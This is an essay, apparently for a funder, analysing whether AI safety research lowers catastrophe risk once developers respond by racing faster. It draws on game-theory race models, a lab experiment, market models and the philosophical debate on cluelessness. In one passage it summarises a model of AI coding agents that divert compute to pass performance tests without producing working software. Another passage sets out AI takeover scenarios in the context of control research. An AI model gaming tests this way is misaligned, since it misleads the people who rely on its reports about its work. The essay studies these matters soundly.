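| 5 | 5% | lower |
| 8 | 8% | lower, but most of the gain is gone |
| 10 | 10% | unchanged |
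| 12 | 12% | higher |

Here the company has to double its speed to cancel the whole gain. If risk rose with the square of speed, going 41 percent faster would be enough.

A company that bore all the harm would not consider itself worse off at speed 12, because it could have stayed at 5. With AI, most of the harm would fall on people who get little of the profit from speed.

### How a race produces the effect

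*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing, from 0 (it doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster).

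Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. In return, the team accepts a greater chance of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. These effects balance when

s = μ / (e × n)

If μ is at least e × n, every team chooses complete safety. When μ and e both equal 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, the risk is 80 percent.

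Armstrong and colleagues' model doesn't include progress in safety research, but it can illustrate why the kind of progress matters. Suppose researchers halve the lead a team gives up for each unit of safety. This has the same effect as doubling μ. The two teams then choose complete safety, and the risk falls from 50 percent to zero.

Suppose that precautions slow teams down as much as before, but skipping them becomes less dangerous. The chance of disaster is d × (1 − s), and research lowers d from its original value of 1. By the same balancing argument, the total risk is 1 − dμ/(en) until the teams have dropped every precaution, after which it is d.

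| Danger of skipping precautions, d | Risk if safety stayed at 0.5 | Safety the two teams choose | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 37.5% | 0.17 | 62.5% |
| 0.67 | 33% | 0 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 12.5% | 0 | 25% |

Halving the danger of skipping precautions leaves the risk where it started, and a smaller improvement leaves it higher. Further research starts to lower the risk only once the teams have no precautions left to drop.

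In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find a similar pattern in a race between two states. At each stage a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version of a technology it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A disaster would harm both states, but a state that waits long enough may master the technology and be able to use it safely.

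In one of their examples, the states are only mildly hostile, one is ahead, and the weaker version carries a 5 percent risk of disaster each time a state deploys it. If the most powerful version carries a risk above about 20 percent, the states can settle on a pattern where neither deploys anything while one is ahead, and both use the weaker version if the other catches up. The overall risk is then about 4 percent. If research cuts the risk of the most powerful version to 16 percent, both states deploy it immediately, and the overall risk rises to about 17 percent. Even if research cut that version's risk to 5 percent, the overall risk would be slightly higher than before the research, because the states would no longer wait.

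States that are more hostile may already be deploying their most powerful weapons. If so, making those weapons safer lowers the risk. Safety research is therefore more likely to help in a hostile race, although hostility never makes the race itself safer in this model. *Safety Not Guaranteed* warns of risk compensation only when competitors are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies.

Added safety can lead developers to take more risks even when they alone would bear the harm. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, model developers who copy whichever strategy is doing well, where a disaster harms only the developer who skipped precautions. If skipping precautions makes development 1.5 times as fast and the final prize is large, developers mostly take precautions when the risk of skipping them is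 above 78 percent and mostly skip them below that. Between 33 and 78 percent, they would all do better if everyone took precautions. In this model, research that lowered the risk from 80 to 70 percent would lead most developers to start skipping precautions.

In all three models, safety research backfires when fear of disaster holds developers back and the research removes enough of that fear to change their behaviour without making the new behaviour safe. Cheaper precautions avoid this problem because they reduce what a careful developer gives up. Cheaper computing power is less reliable, since developers can use it for either safety or performance. According to *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), its effect on safety depends on which of the two improves faster as compute grows.

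### When low risk keeps a race going

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study when two competing firms stop developing more advanced technology. In their model, the risk comes from this development, so a firm that stops can keep earning money from what it has already built. The risk depends only on the more advanced firm. When the risk is low compared with the profit from going further, each firm keeps developing whatever the other does. When the risk is high, each prefers to stop only if the other stops too.

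In one example, advancing the technology raises a firm's profit at a rate of 0.8 per unit of time when the firms are level. Better technology accounts for 0.3 of this, and taking customers from the rival accounts for the other 0.5. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows exponentially at a rate of 0.4. If the firms race for as long as the model allows, they stop when the hazard reaches 0.8. The cumulative hazard by then is

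(0.8 − starting hazard) / 0.4

which is 1.5, or a 78 percent chance of disaster. If research halves the hazard at every level of technology, the firms still stop at 0.8, but they reach it later, with more advanced technology. The cumulative hazard is then 1.75, and the chance of disaster rises to 83 percent. Even if speed won no customers from the rival, halving the hazard would raise the risk, from 22 to 39 percent. Competition makes the race more dangerous in this example, but removing it would not remove risk compensation.

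If the hazard stays constant as technology advances, the firms stop immediately when it is above 0.8 and never stop when it is below 0.3. In the second case, a disaster will eventually happen, although the danger at any moment is smaller.

Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei have described something like the high-risk case. Asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, Hassabis answered "I think so", and Amodei agreed. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms can solve this problem if each sees immediately when the other stops. If they find out only after a delay, a firm that stops falls behind while its rival continues, and both may race until disaster. Low trust has the same result, because neither firm expects the other to stop in response if it stops first.

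Information about capability can increase risk. In Armstrong and colleagues' example with two teams, the risk rises from 50 to 67 percent if the teams learn their own capabilities, and is also 67 percent if they learn each other's. A system for verifying that rivals have stopped may therefore be safer if it reveals little about how advanced they are.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) consider how firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry devotes more of them to speed, and AI is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it arrives. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect the result to be worse than having no AGI, because a firm that dropped out would lose its chance of winning and still suffer from any catastrophe.

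Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. It can also make AGI more dangerous, depending on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical point. UChicago Harris (2026), reporting on the paper, explains that extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because they can spend more on both safety and speed. This matters for safety grants to AI companies, because a grant for work that a company would have funded itself frees the company's own money for other uses, including speed.

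Models differ on the effect of more competitors. In *Competitively Irresponsible* (Polborn, 2025), the most reckless competitor determines whether a level of danger can last, and adding competitors makes everyone less reckless. A funder would need to know which kind of race AI companies are in before counting having fewer of them as a benefit.

### How much of the gain developers give back

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds competition to the 18-month scenario used earlier to value a month of delay. Each of three labs chooses what share of its compute to use for capability research. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all of them, and a lab that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize. Racing labs use 50 percent of their compute for capability research and face a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. If a single rule set the share at the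 level best for the labs jointly, they would take 69 months to finish and face a 6 percent risk.

The gap in risk exists because each lab wants to get ahead of the others and counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates. If arriving early no longer helped a lab win the prize, the risk would fall to 12 percent, closing 91 percent of the gap. But if each lab already counted all the danger it creates, the risk would be 33 percent, and removing the advantage of arriving early would close only the remaining 39 percent of the gap.

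Each cause's share of the gap depends on the order in which they are counted, because the two causes strengthen each other. Gan averages the two orders and attributes 65 percent of the gap to the contest. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the contest's average share falls to 44 percent. Gan sets the strength of the contest at whatever level makes labs in the model choose the assumed speed of 50 percent, rather than measuring how strongly real labs compete. The result therefore shows how much competition would be needed to explain that speed.

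Gan also calculates what happens if safety research becomes more productive. The table compares the risk if labs keep the same research share with the risk after they respond.

| Productivity of safety research | Risk at the original research share | Research share labs choose | Risk after they respond | Part of the gain given back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 75% | 50% | 75% | none |
| 1.25 times | 63% | 61% | 66% | 26% |
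| 1.5 times | 51% | 78% | 59% | 34% |
| Twice | 32% | 95% | 44% | 29% |

The labs offset between a quarter and a third of the reduction in risk, so better safety research still lowers the risk substantially. In the last row they might offset more if they could, but safety takes 5 percent of their compute and they have no more to move into capability research.

Safety research can also make labs slow down. If it is three-quarters as productive as assumed, labs learn too little from a month of delay to justify waiting, so they spend 95 percent of their compute on capability research and the risk is 89 percent. Raising productivity to the assumed level would lead them to cut capability research to 50 percent of their compute. The risk would then fall by 14 points, compared with about 11 if they had spent 50 percent at both levels of productivity. The direction of the response therefore depends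 on whether safety progress mainly makes moving fast less dangerous or gives labs a better reason to wait.

One lab's restraint helps less than a common rule. If one of the three labs adopts the jointly best research share, the others cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent. That drop is 27 percent of the reduction that the same share would achieve if it bound all three. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also expect rivals to slow down when a firm makes a credible commitment. Gan shows that rivals could speed up instead if the prize were smaller relative to what every surviving lab keeps.

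In Gan's model, requiring more safety work does not limit speed either. If every lab must spend 25 percent of its compute on safety, each puts the remaining 75 percent into capability research, but the risk still falls, to 54 percent. Gan applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so in the model it can reduce the risk without slowing the race.

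### How people behaved in a simulated race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online to play a simple race game and analysed the choices of 338 people in 172 pairs. Each person in a pair ran a company competing with the other's. In every round, both chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more.

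The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 units of experimental currency. But winners who had chosen unsafe development could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the proportion of rounds in which they had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on their group.

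Only the maximum risk differed between the groups, so the experiment is close to a direct test of risk compensation. Fernández Domingos and Han predicted beforehand that people would choose unsafe development less often at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60, but they found no significant difference. If people behave the same way at both levels, lowering the maximum from 90 to 60 percent cuts their chance of a setback by a third.

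The 10 percent group, which the researchers added later, chose unsafe development more often than the other two groups. But after the first round, the differences were not statistically significant once the analysis controlled for how each race had gone. People in all three groups often chose unsafe development, which resembles Stafford and colleagues' hostile race, where competitors are already taking the risk and safety improvements are more likely to help.

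The finding about falling behind comes from an exploratory analysis the researchers had not planned in advance. When both players had just chosen safe development, a participant's odds of choosing unsafe development next were 27 to 34 percent higher for each step they were behind. The 27 percent estimate was not statistically significant, and the 34 percent estimate only just was. The rival's previous move was a stronger predictor. When the players were level and a participant had just played safe, the participant's odds of playing unsafe next were nearly twice as high if the rival had just played unsafe.

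The experiment shows that people can repeatedly choose dangerous development without being unusually fond of risk. Participants' attitudes to risk, measured in a separate gambling task, did not predict their choices. But every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much less risk they would have taken without one.

The experiment is even weaker evidence of how strongly an AI company would respond. A company has managers, investors, customers and regulators, and its decisions can take months. Participants risked only their own earnings, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm people outside the race. Researchers can use a game like this to test whether a proposed motive affects people's choices at all, but to estimate the size of the effect in industry, they would need to see what companies did with their schedules and compute after a safety technique became available.

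### When markets reward safety

Competition can also encourage companies to invest in safety. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models a company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers unqualified legal advice. These mistakes cost an agency money or damage its reputation. An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and can take business from the others, so competition generally leads the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximise their combined profits.

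The language model's supplier may invest too little in safety, because the agencies get part of the benefit of a safer model without fully paying for it. A minimum safety standard would raise investment, but a strict one could slow adoption or drive the supplier out of the market.

Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks. Tsoy's result also depends on accidents being costly to the business whose chatbot causes them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the opposite case, where companies have less reason to prevent harms because the harms are spread widely, appear late or are hard to trace. A careful developer can then lose market share by doing extra testing and gain nothing in return.

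In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) asks whether prices can restrain AI agents that divert computing power from the work their owners want. For example, coding agents might use the diverted power to pass a performance test without producing working software. Pinter assumes that agents value both the firm's profits and their test scores. If agents across the economy divert more computing power, firms have less use for human workers and wages fall. Each remaining unit of useful AI work then becomes more profitable, which gives agents a reason to divert less.

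This discipline weakens when diversion makes an economy-wide loss more likely. Such a loss would reduce profits but not test scores, so useful work becomes less attractive to the agents. The economy can then settle into either low or high diversion. Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible parameter values, and their central estimates implied low diversion for now. This is weak evidence, because nobody has measured the preferences that Pinter's model assigns to AI agents.

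Pinter also finds that the benefit of more checking can be partly offset even if developers don't speed up. If every firm spends more on checking its agents, useful AI work increases and wages rise. This makes AI work less profitable, which partly restores the agents' incentive to divert. More checking alone may therefore not make people better off. Under the model's conditions, people do benefit if firms fund the checking with a small coordinated cut in AI capacity.

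### What this means for a funder

Safety work is most likely to keep its benefit when it makes precautions cheaper. Holden Karnofsky had this in mind when he hoped that rivals would copy inexpensive filters against jailbreaks. Armstrong and colleagues recommend steering research towards kinds of AI where developers gain little by skipping precautions. Han and colleagues find that helping careful developers move faster can encourage safety without the over-regulation that punishing careless ones can cause. But *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* warns that subsidising a developer only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals can often do harm.

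Funders can also expect lasting benefits from fixing dangers that developers already accept, because those dangers were not restraining them. Where developers are still holding back out of caution, Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers sometimes wait to share small safety improvements until they add up to a large one. They also suggest making less powerful versions safer, so that developers have a better alternative to the most dangerous one. If a fault harms paying customers, companies have their own reasons to fix it, so a grant may only replace money they would have spent anyway.

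A binding rule on labs matters more for research that makes rapid development less dangerous than for other safety work. The rule could protect the research's benefit without slowing anyone down. In Gan's model, making safety research 1.25 times as productive lowers the risk from 75 to 66 percent if labs are free to respond, and to 63 percent if a rule holds their research share at 50 percent. A rule that also slowed labs to the jointly best pace would lower the risk to about 5 percent, mostly because of the slower pace.

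Developers' response could determine whether the foundation's reliability project is worth funding. The project directly reduces risk by 0.2 percentage points, and in the original example a week of acceleration adds 0.115. If developers also offset 30 percent of the direct reduction by moving faster in response, the net reduction would be only 0.025 points. If they offset more than 42.5 percent, the project would do net harm.

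A rule that fixed the share of compute spent on capability research could prevent that response. But the project might still make powerful AI arrive sooner by making the research more productive or by bringing in revenue for more chips. To keep the full 0.2 points, the rule would have to limit how fast capability itself advances.

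## Whether the sign of the total effect can be known

The estimated net effect of the foundation's reliability project is positive under some assumptions and negative under others. The foundation could choose the most plausible assumptions and act on the result. Some philosophers doubt that this is good enough, because they think nobody can tell whether most attempts to shape AI do more good than harm.

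Someone is clueless about a project, in the sense used here, when they cannot say whether its expected effect is better than, worse than, or exactly as good as the alternative's. A gambler who bets on a fair coin is not clueless in this sense, because they can work out whether the bet is worth taking without knowing how the coin will land.

### Simple and complex cluelessness

In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes a harmless kind of cluelessness from a more serious one. Suppose someone helps an old woman across the road. This delays both of them by a few seconds, and then delays people they meet. A few seconds can change which child a couple conceives, and over a lifetime that child will do far more good or harm than the help did.

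The actual effects don't cancel out. If an action has 10,000 independent effects of equal size, each as likely to be good as bad, the typical total is about 100 times the size of one effect. But their expected total is zero, because for every story in which helping the woman leads to the birth of a murderous dictator, there is an equally plausible story in which walking past her does. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it gives nobody a reason to stop helping.

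Complex cluelessness arises when people have specific reasons to expect large indirect benefits, different reasons to expect large indirect harms, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that gives out bednets to prevent malaria. Saving children's lives also changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few. These arguments are not symmetrical, so the lack of a resolution does not make the two conclusions equally likely.

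Safety work on AI has the same structure, with its direct benefits on one side and acceleration and hidden faults on the other.

Greaves is tentative about how much this matters. People face similar conflicts when they choose a degree or consider giving up caffeine, and most use their judgment without feeling paralysed. Perhaps donors should do the same. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a discussion note, argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes.

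### An adviser without a precise probability

A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. Some philosophers think that when the evidence doesn't favour any single number, a person should have an imprecise credence, which covers every number the evidence allows.

Suppose an adviser is assessing a project that matters only through its effect on timing. It will either bring powerful AI forward by a week or delay it by a week. Speeding up is bad, and at half a percentage point of risk per month, a week is worth 0.115 points. If p is the probability that the project speeds AI up, its expected benefit is

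0.115 × (1 − p) − 0.115 × p = 0.115 × (1 − 2p)

The adviser thinks the evidence allows any p from 0.4 to 0.6. In expectation, the project lowers risk by 0.023 points if p is 0.4 and raises it by the same amount if p is 0.6.

Anthony DiGiovanni (2025) uses a strict rule for such cases in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*. One option is better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every probability that the evidence allows. By this rule, the adviser cannot call the project better or worse than doing nothing.

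The two options are not equally good either, because if they were, any small improvement to one would make it the better option. Suppose the adviser learns that the project also lowers risk directly by 0.01 points. Its expected benefit now ranges from −0.013 to +0.033, so the adviser still can't tell whether it is positive or negative.

Funders can sometimes reach a verdict even when the range of probabilities is wide. If the direct benefit were 0.2 points, as in the reliability project, the total would range from 0.177 to 0.223, so the project would be better than doing nothing under every admissible probability. Showing that funders are clueless therefore requires showing that the range of possible totals includes zero, not just that funders are unsure.

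Carl Shulman, who co-wrote the cost-benefit analysis of catastrophe spending, objects that 0.4 to 0.6 is a suspiciously convenient range. Among ranges of that width, only the one centred on one half gives an average effect of zero. If the range were 0.45 to 0.65, the average would be 0.55, and the project would raise risk by 0.0115 points.

But under DiGiovanni's rule, the adviser still has no verdict when the range isn't centred, because the project lowers risk by 0.0115 points at 0.45 and raises it by 0.0345 points at 0.65. DiGiovanni also rejects the averaging. Giving every number in the range equal weight is itself a precise judgment, and the evidence may support it no better than it supports a single number.

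Shulman argues more broadly that people predict and decide worse when they replace exact probabilities with vague ones. He cites research on political forecasting in which rounding the forecasts made them much less accurate. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, a summary with the same title as Greaves's paper, replies that this begs the question, because any measure of "better decisions" already assumes a precise distribution or precise expected values. The forecasting evidence gives the adviser a good reason to try to narrow the range on questions whose answers will soon be known. It gives much less reason to do so for a grant's total effect, which nobody will ever be able to check.

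### Outcomes nobody has thought of

DiGiovanni argues for wide ranges from unawareness, meaning that people have not thought of some outcomes at all and understand others only as broad categories. "Misaligned AI takes over," for example, could mean that the AI fills the reachable universe with paperclips or that it leaves humans 1 percent of it. One admissible probability distribution might put 80 percent on the paperclips and 20 percent on the other outcome, and another might reverse them. If the paperclip future were worth 0 and the other were worth 1, the expected value of a takeover would range from 0.2 to 0.8.

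He applies this to research on AI control, which aims to stop AI systems from causing catastrophes even if they have goals their developers didn't intend. The model has four long-run futures: AI that has disempowered humanity settles space, relatively benevolent humans do, relatively malevolent humans do, or something else happens. The effect of the research is the change in each future's probability times that future's value, summed over all four.

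In one version, the research makes an AI takeover 2 percentage points less likely. Benevolent humans gain 1 point of that probability, malevolent humans 0.1 and other futures 0.9. If the four futures are worth 0.7, 2, −0.2 and 0, in the order given above, the effect is

(−0.02 × 0.7) + (0.01 × 2) + (0.001 × −0.2) + (0.009 × 0) = +0.0058

If the benevolent humans' future is worth only 0.2, the effect becomes −0.0122. The table shows this and two other ways DiGiovanni changes the sign, each with its own background assumptions.

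| What differs between the two cases | More favourable case | Less favourable case |
|---|---|---|
| A future run by benevolent humans is worth 2, or 0.2 | +0.0058 | −0.0122 |
| The research makes a takeover 0.5 points less likely, or 0.5 points more likely | +0.0005 | −0.0045 |
| Benevolent humans gain all of the 0.2 points taken from a takeover, or only a fifth of them | +0.0010 | −0.0003 |

DiGiovanni says he pulled the numbers "out of thin air" to illustrate that the evidence doesn't support anything more exact. The example shows how easily the sign can change within these ranges, but it doesn't show that a reasonable person has to accept them. The first row, for instance, requires taking seriously the idea that benevolent humans might make worse use of the universe than an AI that overthrew them. Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill have argued that the case for work on AI risk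 holds under any reasonable amount of imprecision. They doubt that any reasonable set of probabilities includes one on which such work saves only 0.001 lives per $100. DiGiovanni thinks they understate how often it could backfire.

He also argues from past surprises. His clearest example in *AMA*, a question-and-answer thread from July 2026, is persuading people to eat less beef. This looked plainly good for animals until campaigners considered that many people would eat smaller animals instead, which means more animals suffer. Similarly, he thinks most early campaigners against AI risk considered their publicity clearly good, though it may have encouraged people to found AI companies.

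One participant replied that campaigners already knew publicity could backfire, since Bostrom had named the problem in 2011, and that they had only misjudged its size. The participant added that since about 2016 people had mostly refined old considerations rather than found new ones. DiGiovanni answered that the campaigners had known of the danger only vaguely, and that such vague knowledge also counts as unawareness. But almost any misjudged risk would count as unawareness on that definition, so the examples are weaker evidence that wholly new considerations will keep overturning today's conclusions.

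### Whether the unknowns cancel out

MacAskill and others reply that if nobody knows whether the unknown effects are good or bad on balance, their expected value is zero, and people can go back to judging by the effects they can estimate. This would reduce complex cluelessness to the simple kind.

DiGiovanni answers that not knowing the direction is different from knowing that the two sides balance. When people discover a new danger in a project, they also learn something about what else they may have missed, and there is no reason to think that what they learn is exactly neutral. He adds that the considerations people notice are a biased sample, since a bias towards action may draw their attention to arguments for intervening, and risk aversion to arguments against.

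A reader of his summary called this good news, because anyone who knows their estimates are biased can correct them. DiGiovanni replied that the evidence suggests biases in several directions, and that the overall correction is ambiguous.

A question in the July thread, posted for the AI model Claude, compared unknown effects to a coin drawn from an urn in which every coin that favours one side is matched by another that favours the other side equally. DiGiovanni agrees that the right credence for either side of such a coin is exactly one half. For unknown effects, he thinks there are general reasons to doubt the symmetry, even if nobody can list the effects themselves. The follow-up question was whether those reasons support only a limited amount of imprecision. The amount matters more to a funder than whether the balance is exact. If the known effects of the reliability project total 0.085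 points, unknown effects of at most 0.05 points in either direction cannot change the sign of the total.

### Whether intuition gets the sign right

People may be able to tell that a project is good without knowing how good. Gregory Lewis argues that forecasters beat chance on hard geopolitical questions without modelling every cause, so their guesses about which actions do more good should also be better than chance.

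Suppose a project will do either 1 point of good or 1 point of harm, and an experienced funder thinks it will do good. Following that judgment gains 0.1 points on average if such judgments are right 55 percent of the time, and loses 0.1 if they are right 45 percent of the time. DiGiovanni thinks nobody has direct evidence about which rate is closer to the truth, because nobody finds out how an action affected the far future. A strong intuition is then one more piece of evidence to weigh, and it may reflect a shared bias.

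This reply has to avoid implying that people are clueless about ordinary decisions too. Richard Ngo, who made a similar point about RLHF's uncertain consequences, objects that people also lack precise models in those decisions and are presumably not clueless about them. DiGiovanni says the cases differ in degree. In his view, people become clueless when comparing their options depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details, and he thinks comparisons of impartial good are well past that point. But *My soft critique of the unawareness argument, in a nutshell* points out that it is unclear where the line falls. The case for AI safety grants could be on either side of it, and DiGiovanni concedes that he has no complete standard for deciding which probabilities are admissible.

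### Keeping options open

A funder who doesn't know what to do could save money, do more research and leave the decision to someone better informed, but DiGiovanni replies that these choices have side effects too. Saved money can't go to urgent projects that might have done a lot of good, and other donors may copy the decision to wait. Someone who spends their free time looking for robust projects may end up choosing a worse one than they would have otherwise.

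*Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me*, a contribution to the 2026 forum debate, argues that such cluelessness is hard to believe. People have good reason to learn even though learning can go wrong in any field, and it is unclear why helping everyone impartially should be so different. The piece concedes that the matter is less obvious than it first seemed, partly because new information can widen an imprecise credence.

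*A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument* gives a more careful version. It compares a person who commits to a project now with one who learns more first and can still choose the same project afterwards. The better-informed person will consider whatever they pick at least as good as the original project. People can therefore know that waiting is at least as good by that person's standards, without knowing what that person will believe.

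The argument works only if waiting removes no options and has no large effects of its own. These conditions are hard to meet in AI. If the foundation keeps its money for a year, the applicants may take other jobs, and developers will have released more powerful models. A researcher who spends an evening reading comes much closer to meeting the conditions. DiGiovanni's examples show that even the reading could backfire, but they don't show that the danger is comparable to the benefit, and his position is least convincing here.

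Another competition entry, *The Learning Trap*, tests the question with simulated agents, some with precise probabilities and some without. One respondent granted that exploring first is worthwhile if the agents have long enough to use what they learn. But nobody knows how long people will have before powerful AI makes the important choices irreversible.

### Letting near-term effects decide

The last main response, called bracketing, is to set aside the effects nobody can weigh and decide based on the rest. If a grant clearly helps people over the next ten years but its later effects are unknown, that help is a reason to make the grant. DiGiovanni says that anyone who accepts bracketing should arguably favour near-term causes over attempts to shape the distant future.

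He objects that there are many ways to divide effects into the ones people can weigh and the ones they can't. One evaluator might count only the workers whom a more reliable model saves from errors, while another might count only a small, definite increase in the chance of one particular disaster, and they would reach opposite verdicts.

*Bottom-up bracketing*, which shared second place in the forum's competition, proposes dividing an action's effects by person. On this view, one action is better than another if it is better for someone and not worse for anyone, ignoring the people for whom no verdict is possible. DiGiovanni says in Aldred and Tremlett's report on the competition, *Results* (2026), that the essay moved him towards this version of bracketing. He still doubts that it would guide many choices, since most actions seem good for some people in the far future and bad for others.

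### Where the exchange stands

The competition drew 76 essays. Its three judges were DiGiovanni and two other philosophers who have written about cluelessness, Andreas Mogensen and Jesse Clifton. They said that no essay had significantly changed their minds, and they withheld a prize of up to $50,000 reserved for one that did. Their verdict is only weak evidence that the argument is sound, because DiGiovanni was judging criticism of his own work and credits Clifton with some of its key points.

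In the winning essay, Elliott Thornley gives a counterexample to the claim that no action is better than any other. Suppose one option saves 100 people if some statement is true, another saves 100 if it is false, and a third saves one person for certain. Someone with no idea whether the statement is true cannot rank either gamble above the certain rescue. But tossing a fair coin to choose between the gambles saves 50 people on average whether or not the statement is true, so it is better than the certain rescue under every admissible probability.

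Thornley concludes that people should avoid options that are not best under any admissible probability distribution, and may choose an option that is uniquely best under at least one. Clifton liked the argument but thought this was a weak reason to choose an option. Working for a relatively responsible AI company might be best under one distribution but terrible under another, under which it would be better to leave and campaign for a pause.

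Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, would replace the yes-or-no rule with degrees. One of Vinding's formulas divides the difference between the midpoints of two options' ranges by the sum of their half-widths. For the adviser's project with its extra benefit of 0.01 points, this gives 0.01/0.023, or 0.43 in favour of going ahead. A score of 1 would mean the low end of the range had just reached zero. Clifton doubted that anyone could state the ends of the ranges clearly enough to use such a formula.

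Thornley's example refutes the claim that no action is ever better than another, at least for someone who can randomise. It gives the foundation little help in choosing between specific grants whose effects it cannot bound. Whether the foundation is clueless about these grants depends on how wide its ranges for their effects should be. DiGiovanni has shown that reasonable-looking ranges can include zero, though, as his critics have shown, he has no agreed way to set them.

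The argument has affected some people's choices. One reader in the forum debate, who works on animal welfare, said they would have been significantly more likely to work on AI safety without DiGiovanni's essays.

### Funding, pausing and doing nothing

Cluelessness is not a reason to refuse the grant. DiGiovanni's rule treats doing nothing as another option with unknown consequences, so a foundation that keeps its money cannot claim to have made the safer choice. A pause also has disputed side effects, so someone who rejects safety grants because of unknown side effects should have the same doubts about supporting or opposing a pause.

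Displaced work also makes the sign harder to know. If a grant draws researchers away from another project that might have been very good or very bad, the range of the grant's possible effects has to include that loss or gain. A grant with a direct benefit of 0.2 points could still have a negative total effect if the other project could have lowered risk by 0.3 points.

DiGiovanni limits his conclusion to impartial altruism and other values that reach very far into the future. People can still base decisions on honesty, compassion or duties to those around them. For the foundation, that might mean keeping its promises to grantees and refusing to fund deceptive research, even if it cannot tell which of its grants make the universe better.

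The argument also weakens if only people alive now count. An AI takeover that kills everyone is then a disaster, whatever the AI later does with the rest of the universe, so the sign change in the first row of the table disappears. The foundation would still need to judge whether a project makes a takeover more or less likely, but it may get some feedback on that within a few years.

Other questions become harder, such as whether speeding up AI is bad, which the adviser assumed. For people alive today, earlier cures would make up for most of the lost research time if McAleese's estimate is right, and a small change in either figure could reverse the sign. If superintelligence greatly lengthened their lives, as Bostrom supposes, even their interests would extend into a future that nobody understands well. Unawareness is much less of a problem for an evaluator who counts only the next few decades.

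## Decision rules for when probabilities are unreliable

Even a foundation that looks only a few decades ahead may have no reliable estimate of how much a project would speed up AI, but it still has to decide whether to fund it. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such cases, but the rules can conflict even on very simple problems.

### One project under several rules

Suppose a project lowers risk by 2 percentage points if its capability spillover is small and raises it by 1 point if the spillover is large, while refusing the project leaves risk unchanged.

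If p is the chance that the spillover is large, the expected reduction in risk is

2 × (1 − p) − 1 × p = 2 − 3p

A foundation that maximises expected value should therefore fund the project if p is below two thirds.

Maximin doesn't require probabilities. The foundation picks the option whose worst possible result is least bad. Funding could add a percentage point of risk and refusing could not, so the foundation refuses.

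Minimax regret also uses no probabilities, but it compares each option with the best choice in each situation. If the foundation funds the project and the spillover turns out to be large, it does 1 point worse than if it had refused. If it refuses and the spillover would have been small, it gives up 2 points of risk reduction. Funding has the smaller maximum regret, so the foundation funds the project.

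Under DiGiovanni's rule for imprecise credences, a range from 0.5 to 0.8 gives no verdict.

| Rule | Funding | Refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, p = 0.5 | +0.5 | 0 | fund |
| Expected value, p = 0.8 | −0.4 | 0 | refuse |
| Maximin (worst result) | −1 | 0 | refuse |
| Minimax regret (largest regret) | 1 | 2 | fund |
| Credence from 0.5 to 0.8 | −0.4 to +0.5 | 0 | no verdict |

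In this example, maximin gives the same answer as being certain that the spillover is large. Minimax regret gives the same answer as treating the two cases as equally likely, as it always does with two options and two possible cases. Anyone who uses either rule to avoid guessing at p therefore makes the same choice as if they had assumed a particular value for it.

The usual objection to maximising expected value is that it requires a more precise probability than anyone can justify. The foundation should fund the project if p = 0.6 and refuse if p = 0.7, but no evidence about a new safety technique is precise enough to distinguish the two.

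Maximin compares options only by their worst cases. A foundation using it would reject the project even if the possible gain were 50 points and the possible loss a hundredth of a point. The recommendation can also change when the foundation looks at total risk instead of changes in risk. Suppose the total risk without the project is 20 percent if spillover is small and 10 percent if it is large. The worst case is then 18 percent with the project and 20 percent without it, so the foundation should fund the project under maximin.

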